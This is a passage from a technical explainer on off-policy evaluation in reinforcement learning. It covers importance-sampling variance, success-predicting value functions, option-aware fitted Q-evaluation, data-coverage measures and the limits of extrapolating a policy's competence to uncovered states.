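The transition probabilities cancel because they are the same under both policies. The estimate is the average over runs of $w$ times the total reward. It is correct on average if we know the probabilities that $\pi_b$ gave to its actions, and if $\pi_b$ has some chance of taking any action that $\pi$ might take.

This estimate can have high variance. Suppose the recorded walker in the corridor stepped left half the time and stood still half the time. For the policy "step left", each step left has a ratio of 2 and each pause has a ratio of 0. Only a run that goes straight from cell 10 to the goal counts as a success, with a weight of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and such a run happens on average once in 2,048 tries. With 1,000 recorded runs, there is a 61% chance that none of them did this, which makes the estimate 0 when the true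 value is 0.5. If exactly one did, the estimate is 1.024, which is too large to be a probability.

The problem also affects policies that are quite similar. If the ratios at different steps are independent and each has a mean square of $c$, the weight has a mean square of $c^H$. Whenever the policies differ, $c$ is greater than 1. Suppose there are two actions, and $\pi$ chooses the first with probability 0.95 while $\pi_b$ chooses it with probability 0.8. Then $c = 0.95^2/0.8 + 0.05^2/0.2 \approx 1.14$, and over 100 steps the weight's mean square reaches about 520,000.

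Bossens and Thomas, in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2024), derive a general bound. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$ and no ratio exceeds $\rho_{\max}$, the weighted total of a run lies between 0 and $H r_{\max}\rho_{\max}^H$. The variance of any quantity confined to a range is at most a quarter of the range squared, so with $n$ runs

$$\text{Var} \le \frac{1}{4n}\big(H\, r_{\max}\, \rho_{\max}^{H}\big)^2$$

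This is only an upper limit, but they note that under some further assumptions the variance does grow exponentially with the length of the run.

Several variants of importance sampling reduce the variance. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which keeps the estimate within the range of the observed totals, but its variance can still grow exponentially. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that reward. This doesn't help in predicting success, because the only reward comes at the end. Doubly robust estimators combine importance sampling with a value estimate, which can come from FQE.

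Bossens and Thomas drop the ratios from states where the choice of action hardly matters, such as those where a lift is carrying the agent. In a lift task without randomness, using 1,000 recorded runs, increasing the task size from 7 to 17 raised the mean squared error of ordinary importance sampling from 0.0067 to 0.3026, but raised that of their version only from 0.0019 to 0.0031. In a version of the task with randomness, dropping ratios improved weighted importance sampling at five of the six sizes but made it worse at the other.

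### Predicting success instead of reward

The number to predict need not be a reward. A *general value function* predicts the discounted sum of any signal $c$ that we can compute from observations:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t c_{t+1} \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is the expected length of the run if the signal is 1 on every step, and the expected number of bumps if the signal is 1 whenever the robot bumps into something.

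As with the docking robot, if the signal is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 on every other step, and $\gamma = 1$, the value equals the probability of success. The signals add up to 1 in a successful run and 0 in a failed one, so the average total across runs is the probability of success. The run has to end at the goal, because otherwise a robot that reached the goal three times would score 3.

This makes the prediction independent of the reward that trained the policy. *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Bagaria, Abbatematteo et al., 2023) describes two methods that lack this separation. Relay Networks, a method from 2018, accepted states where the policy's own value function exceeded a threshold, but the threshold was difficult to choose because the values weren't probabilities. SayCan, a system in which a language model picks skills for a robot,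 avoided this problem by training the skills with a reward whose value function can be read as a probability. That restricts the designer's choice of reward, and that choice can greatly affect how well a policy learns.

### When the policy is still learning

An *option* is a policy with a rule for when it stops and an *initiation set*, the states from which it may start. Hierarchical reinforcement learning combines options into long behaviours. An option's competence region is a natural choice for its initiation set, and Bagaria and colleagues study how to learn this region while the option's policy is still being trained.

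Most earlier methods ran the option, labelled every state on a run by whether that run succeeded or failed, and trained a classifier to generalise from the labels. But these labels become outdated. Early in training, the policy fails from almost everywhere, and the states on those runs keep their failure labels after the policy has improved. Throwing out old labels would waste data, and it is unclear how old a label has to be before it is useless.

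A classifier also discards useful information from runs that go partly right. If a run gets through a difficult stretch, joins the path of an earlier successful run and then fails near the end, all its states get failure labels. TD learning would give the early states some credit, because they led to a state from which the policy has succeeded.

Finally, initiation sets tend to shrink and seldom regrow. The agent starts an option only from states inside its initiation set, so once early failures have pushed a state out, the option gets no more practice there. Its policy is then unlikely to improve from that state, and no new runs can correct the prediction that it will fail. The agent may abandon an option that would have worked with more training.

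To deal with stale labels and wasted runs, Bagaria and colleagues propose the *initiation value function* (IVF), a general value function with the 0/1 success signal and no discount. They learn it with FQE. Old data stay useful because a recorded step only shows where an action led, which doesn't change as the policy improves. They use the current policy to compute the targets, which they update each round. The network's last layer keeps its output between 0 and 1, and in their experiments a state belongs to the initiation set if the output is above 0.5.

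They also propose a weighted classifier, because classifiers are often easier to train than value functions. An example with label $Y$ (1 for success, 0 for failure) gets the weight

$$w(s) = Y\,V(s) + (1-Y)\,\big(1 - V(s)\big)$$

where $V$ is the IVF. If a state has an old failure label and its IVF rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the weight of that label falls from 0.9 to 0.2. An optional variant keeps the weight of every success at 1, on the assumption that a policy that has succeeded once from a state will probably do so again after more training.

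The weights change what the classifier's output means. Suppose the IVF is exactly right and the true success rate from a state is $p$. Successes there have a total weight proportional to $p^2$ and failures to $(1-p)^2$, so an ideal classifier outputs $p^2/\big(p^2 + (1-p)^2\big)$. This output crosses 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5, but it reaches 0.9 when $p$ is only 0.75. If successes instead have a fixed weight of 1, the output crosses 0.5 when $p$ is about 0.38. Anyone who needs a probability should therefore use the IVF itself.

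To stop initiation sets from shrinking, Bagaria and colleagues add an exploration bonus $B(s)$ and include every state where $V(s) + B(s)$ exceeds the threshold. One version of the bonus is the absolute change in the IVF over recent training, which is large where the policy is getting better or worse. The other is $c/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of times the option has started from $s$ and $c$ is a constant. With $c = 0.5$, the bonus is 0.5 after one try and 0.05 after 100. The resulting set includes states from which the policy may not work yet, so it is no longer an estimate of the competence region.

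### Tests in games, grasping and a maze

Bagaria and colleagues tested these ideas in four simulated settings:

| Setting | Task of the options | Starting states | Steps per option | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid FourRooms, a grid of about 19 × 19 cells | reach the centre of a room (4 options) | every empty cell | 50 | 5 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*, first screen | reach a door or a bottom corner, or get the key (5 options) | 100 | 200 | 5 |
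| Robosuite, a robot arm | open a door, flip a lever or move a slider (1 option per task) | 250 per task | 250 | 4 |
| Ant Medium Maze, in the MuJoCo physics simulator | reach successive parts of a maze | random open locations | 200 | 5 |

Experiments in the two games tested the predictions directly. Every episode, the experiments reset the game to each starting state and recorded whether the method would allow the option to start. They then ran the option either way to see whether it succeeded, but only runs from allowed states became training data. The experiments measured both the accuracy of the predictions and the share of starting states from which the policy succeeded. Accuracy alone would be misleading, because a method that never allows the option to start will be right about a policy that never learns to do anything.

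The IVF and the weighted classifier were more accurate than the plain classifier, and the policies trained with them worked from more states. The plain classifier's accuracy fell during training because the policy improved while the predicted set stayed small. The IVF needed the exploration bonus to do well in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it did slightly better without the bonus in FourRooms, perhaps because FourRooms is small enough to explore anyway.

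In the Robosuite tasks, the starting states were 50 grasps of the object, each with five arm positions. The arm was rewarded for moving the object further than before, so the policy's own value function would not have been a probability of success. At the start of each run, the method chose a grasp with probability proportional to its predicted chance of success. On the door, where most grasps work, the plain classifier and even random choice did about as well as the new methods. Few grasps work for the lever and the slider, and only the weighted classifier consistently produced policies with success rates above 50% on them.

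All the methods reached roughly the same prediction accuracy in these tasks. Success rates rose with the number of grasps from which the policy actually worked, and the bonus increased that number. This suggests that the weighted classifier helped mainly by giving the policy better grasps to practise with. However, adding the bonus to the plain classifier helped a lot with the lever but hurt a lot with the door.

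In the maze, a simulated four-legged robot had 1,000 steps to get from one corner to the other. Bagaria and colleagues used deep skill chaining, an algorithm in which the goal of each new option is to reach the initiation set of an earlier one. It had solved this maze before, but with initiation sets that used only the robot's location. When the sets had to use all 30 state variables, the version with a plain classifier failed, while the version with the IVF and the version with the weighted classifier both solved the maze quickly and reliably. The IVF had a slightly better average score, and the weighted classifier varied less between seeds.

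The IVF only suits options with a goal. An option for running as fast as possible, for example, has no success event to predict. Policies that change also remain a problem. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) still lists non-stationarity as a challenge for hierarchical reinforcement learning.

### When the policy is fixed

A policy that no longer changes is easier to evaluate. Its labels become outdated only if the world changes, and Bagaria and colleagues consider plain classification sound in this case. Leaving a state out of the set also cannot deprive the policy of useful practice, because it is no longer learning.

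The estimated set can still be too small if the evaluator stops testing states that have failed. For example, a state with a true success rate of 0.9 has a one in ten chance of failing its first run, and would then be permanently excluded. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing starting states without regard to the current estimate.

The classifier still learns inefficiently from partly successful runs. A failed run from cell 10 gives a valid outcome for each cell it visited, so the classifier's estimates are right on average. But the classifier doesn't use the fact that cell 10 leads to cell 7, so it usually needs more runs than TD learning to reach the same accuracy.

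### Policies that commit to an option

A robot might run its old policy until that policy stops, then switch to a fallback. This combination is a *hierarchical policy*, in which a high-level policy $\mu$ picks an option, which acts until it ends. FQE cannot evaluate such a policy directly because it needs a rule that gives actions from the state alone, and a hierarchical policy's action also depends on which option is active.

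An obvious workaround is to pretend that the policy picks a new option at every step:

$$\pi_M(a\mid s) = \sum_o \mu(o\mid s)\,\pi_o(a\mid s)$$

Choosing an action at random once and sticking to it is a different policy from choosing again at every step. Suppose a robot is three cells from an exit on its left and three cells from another on its right, and picks "go left" or "go right" with equal probability. If it sticks to its first choice, it gets out in three steps. If it picks again at every step, it takes nine steps on average. With a limit of five steps, the success rates are 100% and 44%, respectively.

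Deng and Hanna (2026), in *Intra-Option Fitted Q-Evaluation*, call the difference in value between the two policies the *option commitment gap*. They prove that FQE with the workaround converges to the value of the wrong policy, so more data cannot remove the gap. Their solution is to learn a value $Q(s,o)$ for each pair of a state and an active option. If $\beta_o(s')$ is the probability that option $o$ ends on arriving in $s'$, then

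$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_o}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma\big((1-\beta_o(s'))\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\sum_{o'}\mu(o'\mid s')\,Q(s',o')\big)\Big]$$

The option either continues, or it ends and $\mu$ picks another. The data don't have to record which option was active, or even come from a policy with options, because an action's effect in a given state doesn't depend on what led to it. Each recorded step therefore provides a target for every option.

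The recorded actions may still differ from those the option would choose, and Deng and Hanna offer two ways to handle this. The *ratio version* weights each recorded step by how much more likely its action is under the option than in the data. It uses one ratio at a time, which avoids a product that grows with the length of the run, but it requires estimating how likely each action was in the data. The *sampling version* learns a separate value for each action and averages over actions drawn from the option. It needs no ratios, but it relies on values for actions that may not appear in the data.

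They tested both versions on a simulated ant robot with four walking options and on a robot arm that solves a button puzzle with three options (move, press and lift). They compared both with a 2017 importance-sampling method by Guo, Thomas and Brunskill that works only if the data include the options. The table shows mean squared errors for some of the tasks, averaged over ten seeds. Errors for the puzzles are in thousands.

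| Task | Data from a policy with options? | Importance sampling | FQE with workaround | Ratio version | Sampling version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | yes | 6.35 | 1.07 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Large maze | yes | 79.2 | 14.85 | 1.51 | 0.84 |
| Large maze | no | – | 13.18 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| 3 × 3 puzzle | yes | 7.2 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 × 3 puzzle | no | – | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 × 6 puzzle | yes | diverged | 301.7 | 436.1 | 46.4 |
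| 4 × 6 puzzle | no | – | 37.4 | 23.8 | 15.5 |

In the large maze with data from options, FQE with the workaround estimated the value of $\pi_M$ fairly well, with an error of 1.96, but its error as an estimate of the real policy's value was 14.85. When the data came from a policy without options, its error in this maze stayed about the same when the dataset grew from 20 to 400 runs (the usual size was 200). The result for the 4 × 6 puzzle is less clear. With data from a policy without options, the workaround's estimate was closer to the real policy's value than to that of $\pi_M$, so other errors must also have been large.

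Importance sampling did worse in larger mazes, as the variance formula predicts. In a small grid world with short runs, its average error was still higher than that of the new methods, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

The ratio version did badly on puzzles when the data came from options. Moving, pressing and lifting require very different actions, so the data from one option contain almost none of the actions the others need, and the ratios become enormous. Deng and Hanna recommend the sampling version when nobody knows how the data were generated.

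Both versions require the evaluator to know each option's policy and stopping rule, and the data must include the actions that every option would take. The experiments used at most five options. They also scored a single number for each policy, its expected return from the task's usual starting states. Mapping a competence region requires accurate estimates for individual states, which the experiments did not test.

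## When can data from one region predict performance in another?

When we evaluate a policy beyond the region it was designed for, we usually have plenty of data from some states and little or none from the others. Every method described so far will still produce an estimate for the states without data, but how reliable that estimate is depends on what we can assume about those states.

### Two worlds with the same data

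Suppose we have unlimited data from a set of *covered* states, so we know exactly what the policy's action does in each of them. Imagine two worlds that are identical in the covered states. Everywhere else, the policy always succeeds in world A and always fails in world B.

For a run that starts in state $s$, let $u(s)$ be the probability that it leaves the covered states before it finishes, and let $c(s)$ be the probability that it succeeds without leaving. Both depend only on the covered states, so they are the same in both worlds. The policy's success rate is $c(s) + u(s)$ in world A and $c(s)$ in world B. The data are the same too, so any method gives the same estimate $x$ in both, and its two errors satisfy

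$$|x - c(s)| + |x - c(s) - u(s)| \ge u(s)$$

At least one of the errors is therefore $u(s)/2$ or more. Neither a better algorithm nor more data from the covered states can lower this bound.

The same reasoning gives bounds on the true success rate $p(s)$ that hold in any world consistent with the data:

$$c(s) \le p(s) \le c(s) + u(s)$$

To get the lower bound, we count every exit from the covered states as a failure by solving the Bellman equation with a value of 0 for the uncovered states. To get the upper bound, we count every exit as a success by solving it again with a value of 1. Solving with two extreme values would also have shown Dean and colleagues how much their results depended on the single value they chose for *out*.

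The bounds are useful when the policy rarely leaves the covered states. In the version of the corridor where cell 4 sends the walker back to cell 7 one time in five, data from cells 1 to 4 show that the success rate from cell 4 is between 0.8 and 1, and the true rate is 0.889.

Data from covered states cannot, on their own, narrow down the success rate from an uncovered state. In the original corridor, suppose we have data from cells 1 to 6 only. Every run from these cells succeeds, so a line fitted to the results is flat and predicts a success rate of 1 at cell 7, where the true rate is 0.5. The line fits the data perfectly, so the usual formula for its margin of error gives zero. But a run from cell 7 starts outside the covered states, so $u(7) = 1$ and the data alone allow any success rate from 0 to 1.

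Data from cells 8 to 10 would not help without data from cell 7, because every run from those cells passes through cell 7. Adding data from cell 7 as well would make it possible to predict performance in all four cells. It therefore makes sense to collect new data where runs most often leave the covered states.

### Covering the policy's actions

Coverage has to include both each state and the action the policy takes there. Suppose the recorded walker visited cell 7 thousands of times, always took the detour, and always reached the goal. The policy "step left" crosses the bad floor from cell 7, and these runs contain no information about that crossing. The two-world argument applies again, with worlds that differ only in whether the floor holds.

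The standard way to measure coverage compares how often the policy and the data visit each pair of state and action. Let $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that the policy spends on the pair, with later steps discounted, and let $\mu^D(s,a)$ be the pair's share of the data. The *density-ratio coverage* is

$$C_{\max} = \max_{s,a} \frac{\mu^\pi(s,a)}{\mu^D(s,a)}$$

A small $C_{\max}$ means good coverage. If the data never include a pair that the policy uses, $C_{\max}$ is infinite. Error bounds typically grow with coverage parameters like $C_{\max}$, as Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*. In many of these bounds, the main term is proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the coverage parameter and $n$ is the number of recorded steps, so if $C$ is 100 times larger, the same guarantee requires 100 times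 as much data.

The maximum puts too much weight on rare pairs. Suppose the policy spends 1% of its time on one pair that makes up only 0.01% of the data, and the rest of its time on a pair that makes up the rest of the data. Then $C_{\max} = 100$. A tighter measure is

$$C_2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu^\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu^D(s,a)}$$

which is only about 2 in this example, because a pair that the policy rarely visits has little effect on its average result.

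Both measures depend on where the policy starts. Runs that start in cell 6 cover starts from cells 1 to 6, but both measures are infinite for a start in cell 8. A dataset can therefore be good enough to estimate a policy's average score from its usual starting states but useless for mapping its competence region.

### How an error spreads and grows

Suppose the data show the result of stepping left from every cell except cell 7. If fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) extrapolates a success rate of 1 for crossing the bad floor, when the true rate is 0.5, its estimates for cells 8, 9 and 10 will also be 1, even with unlimited data from those cells. Researchers call this *extrapolation error*.

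If every covered pair has its own separate estimate, the error at a covered state $s$ is

$$\hat p(s) - p(s) = \sum_{e} g(s,e)\,\big(\hat p(e) - p(e)\big)$$

where $g(s,e)$ is the probability that $e$ is the first uncovered pair the run reaches. These probabilities add up to $u(s)$, which is at most 1. The error can therefore spread to covered states but cannot grow on the way.

Errors can grow without limit when states share adjustable numbers, the method bootstraps, and the data come from a different policy, a combination often called the *deadly triad*. In the earlier example of divergence, the estimates for states A and B were $w$ and $2w$, the true values were 0, and the data contained only steps from A to B. With a discount factor of 0.9, each round of FQE replaces $w$ with $0.9 \times 2w = 1.8w$, so an initial error of 1 grows to more than 127,000 after 20 rounds.

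Removing any one of the conditions stops the growth. If A and B have separate estimates, the error at A is 0.9 times the error at B. If the method learns from the total rewards of complete runs instead of bootstrapping, it finds $w = 0$ immediately. If the data include equal numbers of steps from A to B and from B to the end of the run, as the policy's own runs from A would, each round multiplies $w$ by only 0.36.

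### Growing a set of trusted states

Boyan and Moore (1994), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that estimates diverged even in very simple problems. They were looking for the best policy rather than evaluating a fixed one, so each update used the available action with the best estimated value. They still bootstrapped, and they sampled states from the whole space rather than from those a policy would visit.

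In Boyan and Moore's simplest problem, a walker crosses a square with sides of length 1 to reach the top right corner. Each step is 0.05 long and adds a penalty of 0.5. The lowest possible total penalty from position $(x, y)$ is $20 - 10x - 10y$, which a quadratic function can represent exactly. But when they fitted a quadratic to 256 sampled states in each round, the estimates diverged.

The problem arose in the early rounds, when the correct estimates were flat across most of the square and dropped to 0 near the goal. A quadratic cannot match that shape, and the fitted one was too low in the corner opposite the goal. In the next round, stepping away from the goal therefore looked better, which made the estimates in that corner even lower. The resulting policy led in the wrong direction. A linear fit reached the right answer after more than 500 rounds, but Boyan and Moore consider this luck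 because its intermediate estimates were wrong.

More flexible methods also failed on some problems. Locally weighted regression, which relies mostly on nearby points, worked in the empty square but diverged once the square contained two puddles with a penalty for crossing them. It could fit the true values for that problem almost perfectly, but it also had to fit the intermediate estimates in each round. In another problem, a car too weak to climb a hill directly had to reverse up the opposite slope first. Locally weighted regression worked there, but a neural network diverged.

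Their remedy, called Grow-Support, keeps a set of trusted states and expands it outwards from the goal:

1. Start with the goal states, which have a cost of 0.
2. Fit the function to the trusted states only.
3. From each other sampled state, try every action and then follow the policy that looks best according to the fitted function. If this rollout reaches the goal at no more than the predicted cost plus a small tolerance, add the state to the trusted set with its actual cost.
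4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set stops growing.

Grow-Support still extrapolates, but a rollout has to confirm each extrapolation before the method relies on it. In the empty square, the trusted set grew from 4 states to 12 and then to all 256, because the quadratic fitted to states near the goal was also right everywhere else. In the square with puddles, the trusted set reached 253 states within five rounds. In the car problem, it stopped at 206 after 14 rounds. The other 50 states lay near the boundary where the cost jumps, between starts from which the car can drive straight up and starts from which it has to reverse.

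We can adapt this idea to a fixed policy by using the policy's own action instead of trying every action. A success predictor trained on cells 1 to 6 would predict 1 for cell 7, but about half of the rollouts from there would fail. The evaluator could then correct the estimate for cell 7 before using it for cell 8. This requires starting runs in new states. It also takes more rollouts per state than Boyan and Moore needed, because their problems had no randomness, while a single rollout from cell 7 could easily succeed by chance.

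### Good features are not enough

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved a limit that applies to every algorithm, including those that do not diverge. They assume that each state and action is described by $d$ numbers, called features, and that the values of every policy are exactly weighted sums of these features. They also assume that the data are spread as evenly as possible over the directions in feature space. In ordinary regression, these assumptions would make it easy to predict values everywhere. But for tasks with $H$ steps, any algorithm needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples in the worst case to get a useful estimate.

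The proof also uses two worlds. Each step of the task has $m = d/2$ ordinary states and one special state. The data come only from ordinary states, but the policy starts in the first step's special state, and every action there leads to the next step's special state, and so on, so the policy never visits a state in the data.

The features link the two kinds of state so that, at each step, the value of the special state is $\sqrt{m}$ times the value of moving from an ordinary state to the next special state. At the last step, the ordinary states give a random reward of 1 or −1 with mean $r_0$. In one world $r_0 = 0$, and in the other $r_0 = m^{-H/2}$. Going back from the last step to the first multiplies the value by $\sqrt{m}$ $H$ times, so the policy's value is 0 in the first world and 1 in the second.

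The data differ only in that final reward. With $d = 20$ and $H = 10$, the chance of a reward of 1 is 0.5 in one world and 0.500005 in the other. Telling these apart takes on the order of $10^{10}$ samples, or $10^{20}$ when $H = 20$.

Unlike the two worlds at the start of this section, these worlds could be distinguished with unlimited data, because the linear assumption links the special states to the ordinary ones. But that assumption also amplifies every error in the data by $\sqrt{m}$ at each step. The features are covered as well as they can be, yet the density-ratio coverage is infinite. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed datasets, adds that even if all policies have linear values, knowing one policy's return gives no information about another's.

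This is a worst case, and Wang, Foster and Kakade describe two ways to avoid it. One is to use data that closely match the states and actions the policy would visit. Their bound on the squared error contains a factor $C_h$ for the mismatch at each step. These factors multiply, so a factor of 1.5 at each of 20 steps gives a product of about 3,300.

The other is *completeness*, which means that one Bellman update turns any weighted sum of the features into another weighted sum of them. FQE can then fit the target in every round, which the quadratic in Boyan and Moore's square could not do. Completeness is a demanding condition, and adding a feature can destroy it because the update of the new feature may not be a weighted sum of the features, even though the addition never makes the true values harder to represent.

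### Testing features from trained networks

The features of a trained neural network might be good enough to avoid the worst case. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, tested this on six standard simulated control tasks. They trained a policy for each task and took the features from the last hidden layer of its value network, so the features could represent the policy's values. They then evaluated the policy using one million of its own steps, with or without added data from other policies.

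The additional data usually made the estimates worse. The table shows typical errors for two simulated walking robots when the added steps came from random behaviour. The estimates came from least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), which solves for the weights directly instead of in rounds. The true values averaged about 321 for Hopper and 337 for Walker2d.

| Random steps added | Error, Hopper | Error, Walker2d |
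|---|---|---|
| none | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

The data still included the policy's own million steps, so the density-ratio coverage never exceeded about 3. The larger errors probably arose because the features were not complete. The random steps then made the regression fit states for which the network had not learned useful features, which worsened its fit on the states that mattered.

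FQE did much worse in some cases. Wang, Wu and colleagues added a million steps from one of four weaker policies in each task and tested whether FQE could tell the original policy from the weaker one. The typical error was smaller than the true difference between the two policies in only 5 of the 24 cases, 4 of them in the same task. In 9 cases the error exceeded 1,000. These results were optimistic because they used the true values to choose the best setting for each method.

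They also derived a formula that explains the growth. Apart from new errors due to noise and regularisation, each round of FQE multiplies the error in the weights by $\gamma L$, where

$$L = \hat\Lambda^{-1}\,\frac{\Phi^\top \bar\Phi}{N}$$

Each row of $\Phi$ contains the features of one of the $N$ recorded state-action pairs. The same row of $\bar\Phi$ contains the features of the next state and the policy's action there. $\hat\Lambda$ is essentially the average outer product of each recorded feature vector with itself. In the example with states A and B, $L = 2$ and $\gamma L = 1.8$. An evaluator can compute $L$ from the data and check whether repeated multiplication by $\gamma L$ makes errors grow. If it doesn't, the estimates will not diverge, but they may still be wrong.

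Wang, Wu and colleagues point out that importance sampling would have worked well in these experiments, because the policy being evaluated generated at least 30% of the data. That would rarely be true of a policy applied in a new region.

### Recent results on coverage

Theoretical work since 2025 has found weaker conditions under which evaluation is possible. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, keep the assumption that every policy has linear values but don't require completeness. Instead, the data must consist of complete runs of a known policy. If any policy could reach a pair of state and action at some step with probability $\nu$, the data must contain that pair at that step with a probability of at least $\nu/C_0$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, an error of at most $\epsilon$ then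 takes

$$n \approx \frac{C_0^5\,H^7\,d^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

runs. Doubling the number of steps multiplies this by 128, whereas in the earlier lower bound it squares the number of samples. The formula is not a practical guide to how much data to collect. With $C_0 = 2$, $H = d = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it gives about $3 \times 10^{13}$ runs, even before constants.

Complete runs help because, unlike separate samples from each step, they show how states and actions at different steps are connected. The linear assumption still has to hold for all policies. Tkachuk and colleagues cite an earlier proof that if it holds only for the evaluated policy, the amount of data must grow exponentially with $H$. *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (2026) describes an algorithm for the related problem of finding a good policy. The algorithm needs only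 $H$ regressions and allows the values to be approximately linear.

The coverage condition in this result is very strong, because the data must include everything that any policy could reach from the start. The special states in the lower bound violate it, as does an unrecorded crossing of cell 7. The result therefore allows better use of data from the larger state space but still requires them.

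Amortila and colleagues assume only that the evaluated policy's own values are linear, and ask which measure of coverage then determines the error. They study LSTDQ, a version of LSTD for values of state–action pairs. It finds the weights $\theta$ by solving $A\theta = b$, where

$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s,a)\big(\phi(s,a) - \gamma\,\phi(s',a')\big)^\top\big], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s,a)\,r\big]$$

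Here $\phi$ is the vector of features and $a'$ is the policy's action in the next state $s'$. In the example with A and B, the equation is $(1 - 1.8)\,w = 0$, which gives the correct answer, $w = 0$, although FQE diverges. But with a discount factor of 0.5, the equation becomes $0 \times w = 0$ and has no unique solution. With discount factors close to 0.5, small errors in the data cause large errors in $w$.

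Their measure, *feature-dynamics coverage*, uses the matrix $B$ that best predicts the next features from the current ones. Starting from the average features $\phi_0$ at the beginning of a run, they apply $B$ repeatedly and take a discounted average:

$$\mu_\phi = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0}\gamma^t B^t \phi_0, \qquad C_\phi = \mu_\phi^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu_\phi$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data. $C_\phi$ is small if the data vary enough in the directions of the predicted features. If the sum doesn't converge, an equivalent formula in terms of $A$ still works. For large $n$, the error in the policy's average return is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C_\phi/n}$. With a separate feature for every state-action pair, $C_\phi$ equals $C_2$.

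If each feature stands for a group of states, $C_\phi$ measures how well the data cover the groups. Cell 7 then counts as covered if it belongs to the same group as cell 6, but the guarantee holds only if the two cells have the same value. The choice of features can therefore make an uncovered state count as covered, but only by adding an assumption about that state.

### What makes new states predictable

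One such assumption is that success rates change gradually. If moving one unit of distance changes the success rate by at most $K$, a state at distance $\delta$ from a state with success rate $p$ has a rate between $p - K\delta$ and $p + K\delta$. In the corridor, the rate drops by 0.5 between cells 6 and 7, so $K$ must be at least 0.5 per cell. With $K = 0.5$, the data from cell 6 put the rate at cell 7 between 0.5 and 1 but allow any rate at cell 8. The data from cells 1 to 6 suggest $K = 0$, which is too low, so choosing $K$ correctly requires knowledge of the floor.

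Success can change abruptly between nearby starting states even when the physics is smooth. If each step can increase the distance between two runs by 10%, runs that start a centimetre apart can be more than a metre apart after 50 steps. Nearby runs are likely to have the same outcome if each step brings them closer together. In Vona and Lauga's fluid, nearby drops came together vertically and moved apart horizontally, which fits the shape of the competence region in their study.

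Symmetry allows predictions over larger distances. If mirroring a state also mirrors the effects of actions, the definition of success and the policy's behaviour, the success rate is the same in both states. All three conditions are necessary. The flow in Vona and Lauga's square was symmetric from left to right, but they trained the policy only from a point on the left, so it may behave differently on the right and results from one half may not apply to the other.

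A more general condition uses an *abstraction*, which puts states into groups. Suppose the policy has the same chance of succeeding, failing or moving to any given group on the next step from any two states in the same group. Then the success rate is the same throughout each group, because the two states have the same chance of success within one step, then within two steps, and so on. If a new state belongs to a group that the data cover, we can predict its success rate without visiting it.

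It is easy to choose the wrong groups. If we group the corridor's cells by whether their floor is good or bad, cells 6 and 8 both go in the good group. But their success rates differ because the next cell is safe for one and bad for the other.

The exact condition is also stricter than necessary. It separates cell 1 from cell 2 because only cell 1 leads directly to the goal. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) relaxes the condition by weighting each mismatch by how often a policy encounters it. In a long corridor, only one step of a run reaches the goal, so treating all the other cells as one group causes a small average mismatch.

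One paper studies agents that train from some starting states and are tested from others, possibly with no overlap. An agent sees only observations, so its state is its whole history of observations and actions, which can take infinitely many forms. Without an abstraction that groups histories, the paper's bound on the agent's loss counts the maximum possible value as lost for the time spent in histories the agent has never seen, much like counting every exit from the training region as a failure.

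With an abstraction $\phi$ that sorts histories into finitely many groups, they consider the policy $\pi^\phi$ that is best in the grouped version of the training task. Their main theorem limits how much worse it does than the best policy $\pi^\star$ from the test starts:

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi^\phi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{d}\Big(\varepsilon_r + \frac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\,\varepsilon_p + \varepsilon_r' + \frac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\,\varepsilon_p'\Big)$$

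$J$ is the expected discounted reward from the test starts, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. The errors $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ measure how much the grouped rewards and transitions differ from the real ones. The errors $\varepsilon_r'$ and $\varepsilon_p'$ measure how much the grouped task changes when the starts change. The sum includes the errors weighted by the visits of $\pi^\star$ and the errors weighted by the visits of $\pi^\phi$. If all four errors are zero, a policy learned close to the goal is also optimal from any distance.

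The theorem bounds the loss of a learned policy, not the error in estimating a fixed policy's performance. In a related result for fixed policies, Mustakim and Lehnert prove that a policy has similar values in two models if the models have similar rewards and transitions in the states the policy visits.

A game of "hot and cold" on an infinite grid illustrates the theorem. After each move, the agent learns only whether it got closer to the goal or further away. It was trained from starting points within three steps of the goal and tested from starting points up to 50 steps away. The agent chose each action by looking up its last $k$ actions and observations in a table built from all the training starting points.

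Remembering only one or two steps led to many mistakes, and four steps worked best. With longer memories, the agent more often met sequences that were not in the table and had to act at random. Four steps were enough to work out the direction of the goal, but longer sequences also depended on the agent's position, which was new in the tests. The agent made more mistakes in total from more distant starts, but not more relative to the distance.

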